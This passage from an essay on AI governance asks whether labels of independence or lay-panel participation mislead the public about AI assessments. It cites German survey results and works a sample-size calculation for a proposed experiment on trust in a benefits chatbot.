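If signs of independence raise trust, organisations have a reason to display them even when their assessments are not independent. Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, described auditors as independent even though the audited company would choose and pay them. In finance, auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce audits that favour the client. In 2002, the United States created a public board to oversee auditors of listed companies.

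A lay panel has the same weakness, because an onlooker sees ordinary people on it even if the developer controls everything they do. The German respondents, who valued an opinion as much as consent, might not have asked how much influence the members had. An onlooker would have much better grounds for trust if someone other than the developer chose the panel, the members published their findings in their own words, and the developer listed what it had changed and what it had refused to.

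Any early gain in trust may also fade. In preliminary results from Germany, people who believed that humans were involved in an AI system rated it as more trustworthy at first, but the difference disappeared after they used it. They were also more inclined to follow the system's advice. This is a risk for participation too, because a label can do harm if it leads people to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies.

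An experiment on all this would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could write a sound and an unsound assessment of the same benefits chatbot, and tell half the readers of each that claimants had taken part. They would then ask separately about trust in the assessment, the agency and the chatbot. The Chinese results suggest planning for an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about

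2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people with the participation label and as many without it, or about 3,100 in all. Finding out whether the label raises trust in the sound assessment more than in the unsound one takes a larger sample. If that difference is also a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment needs about 12,500 people. A survey that size is expensive for a university team but well within the means of a government that wants to know whether its public panels help people to trust the right assessments.
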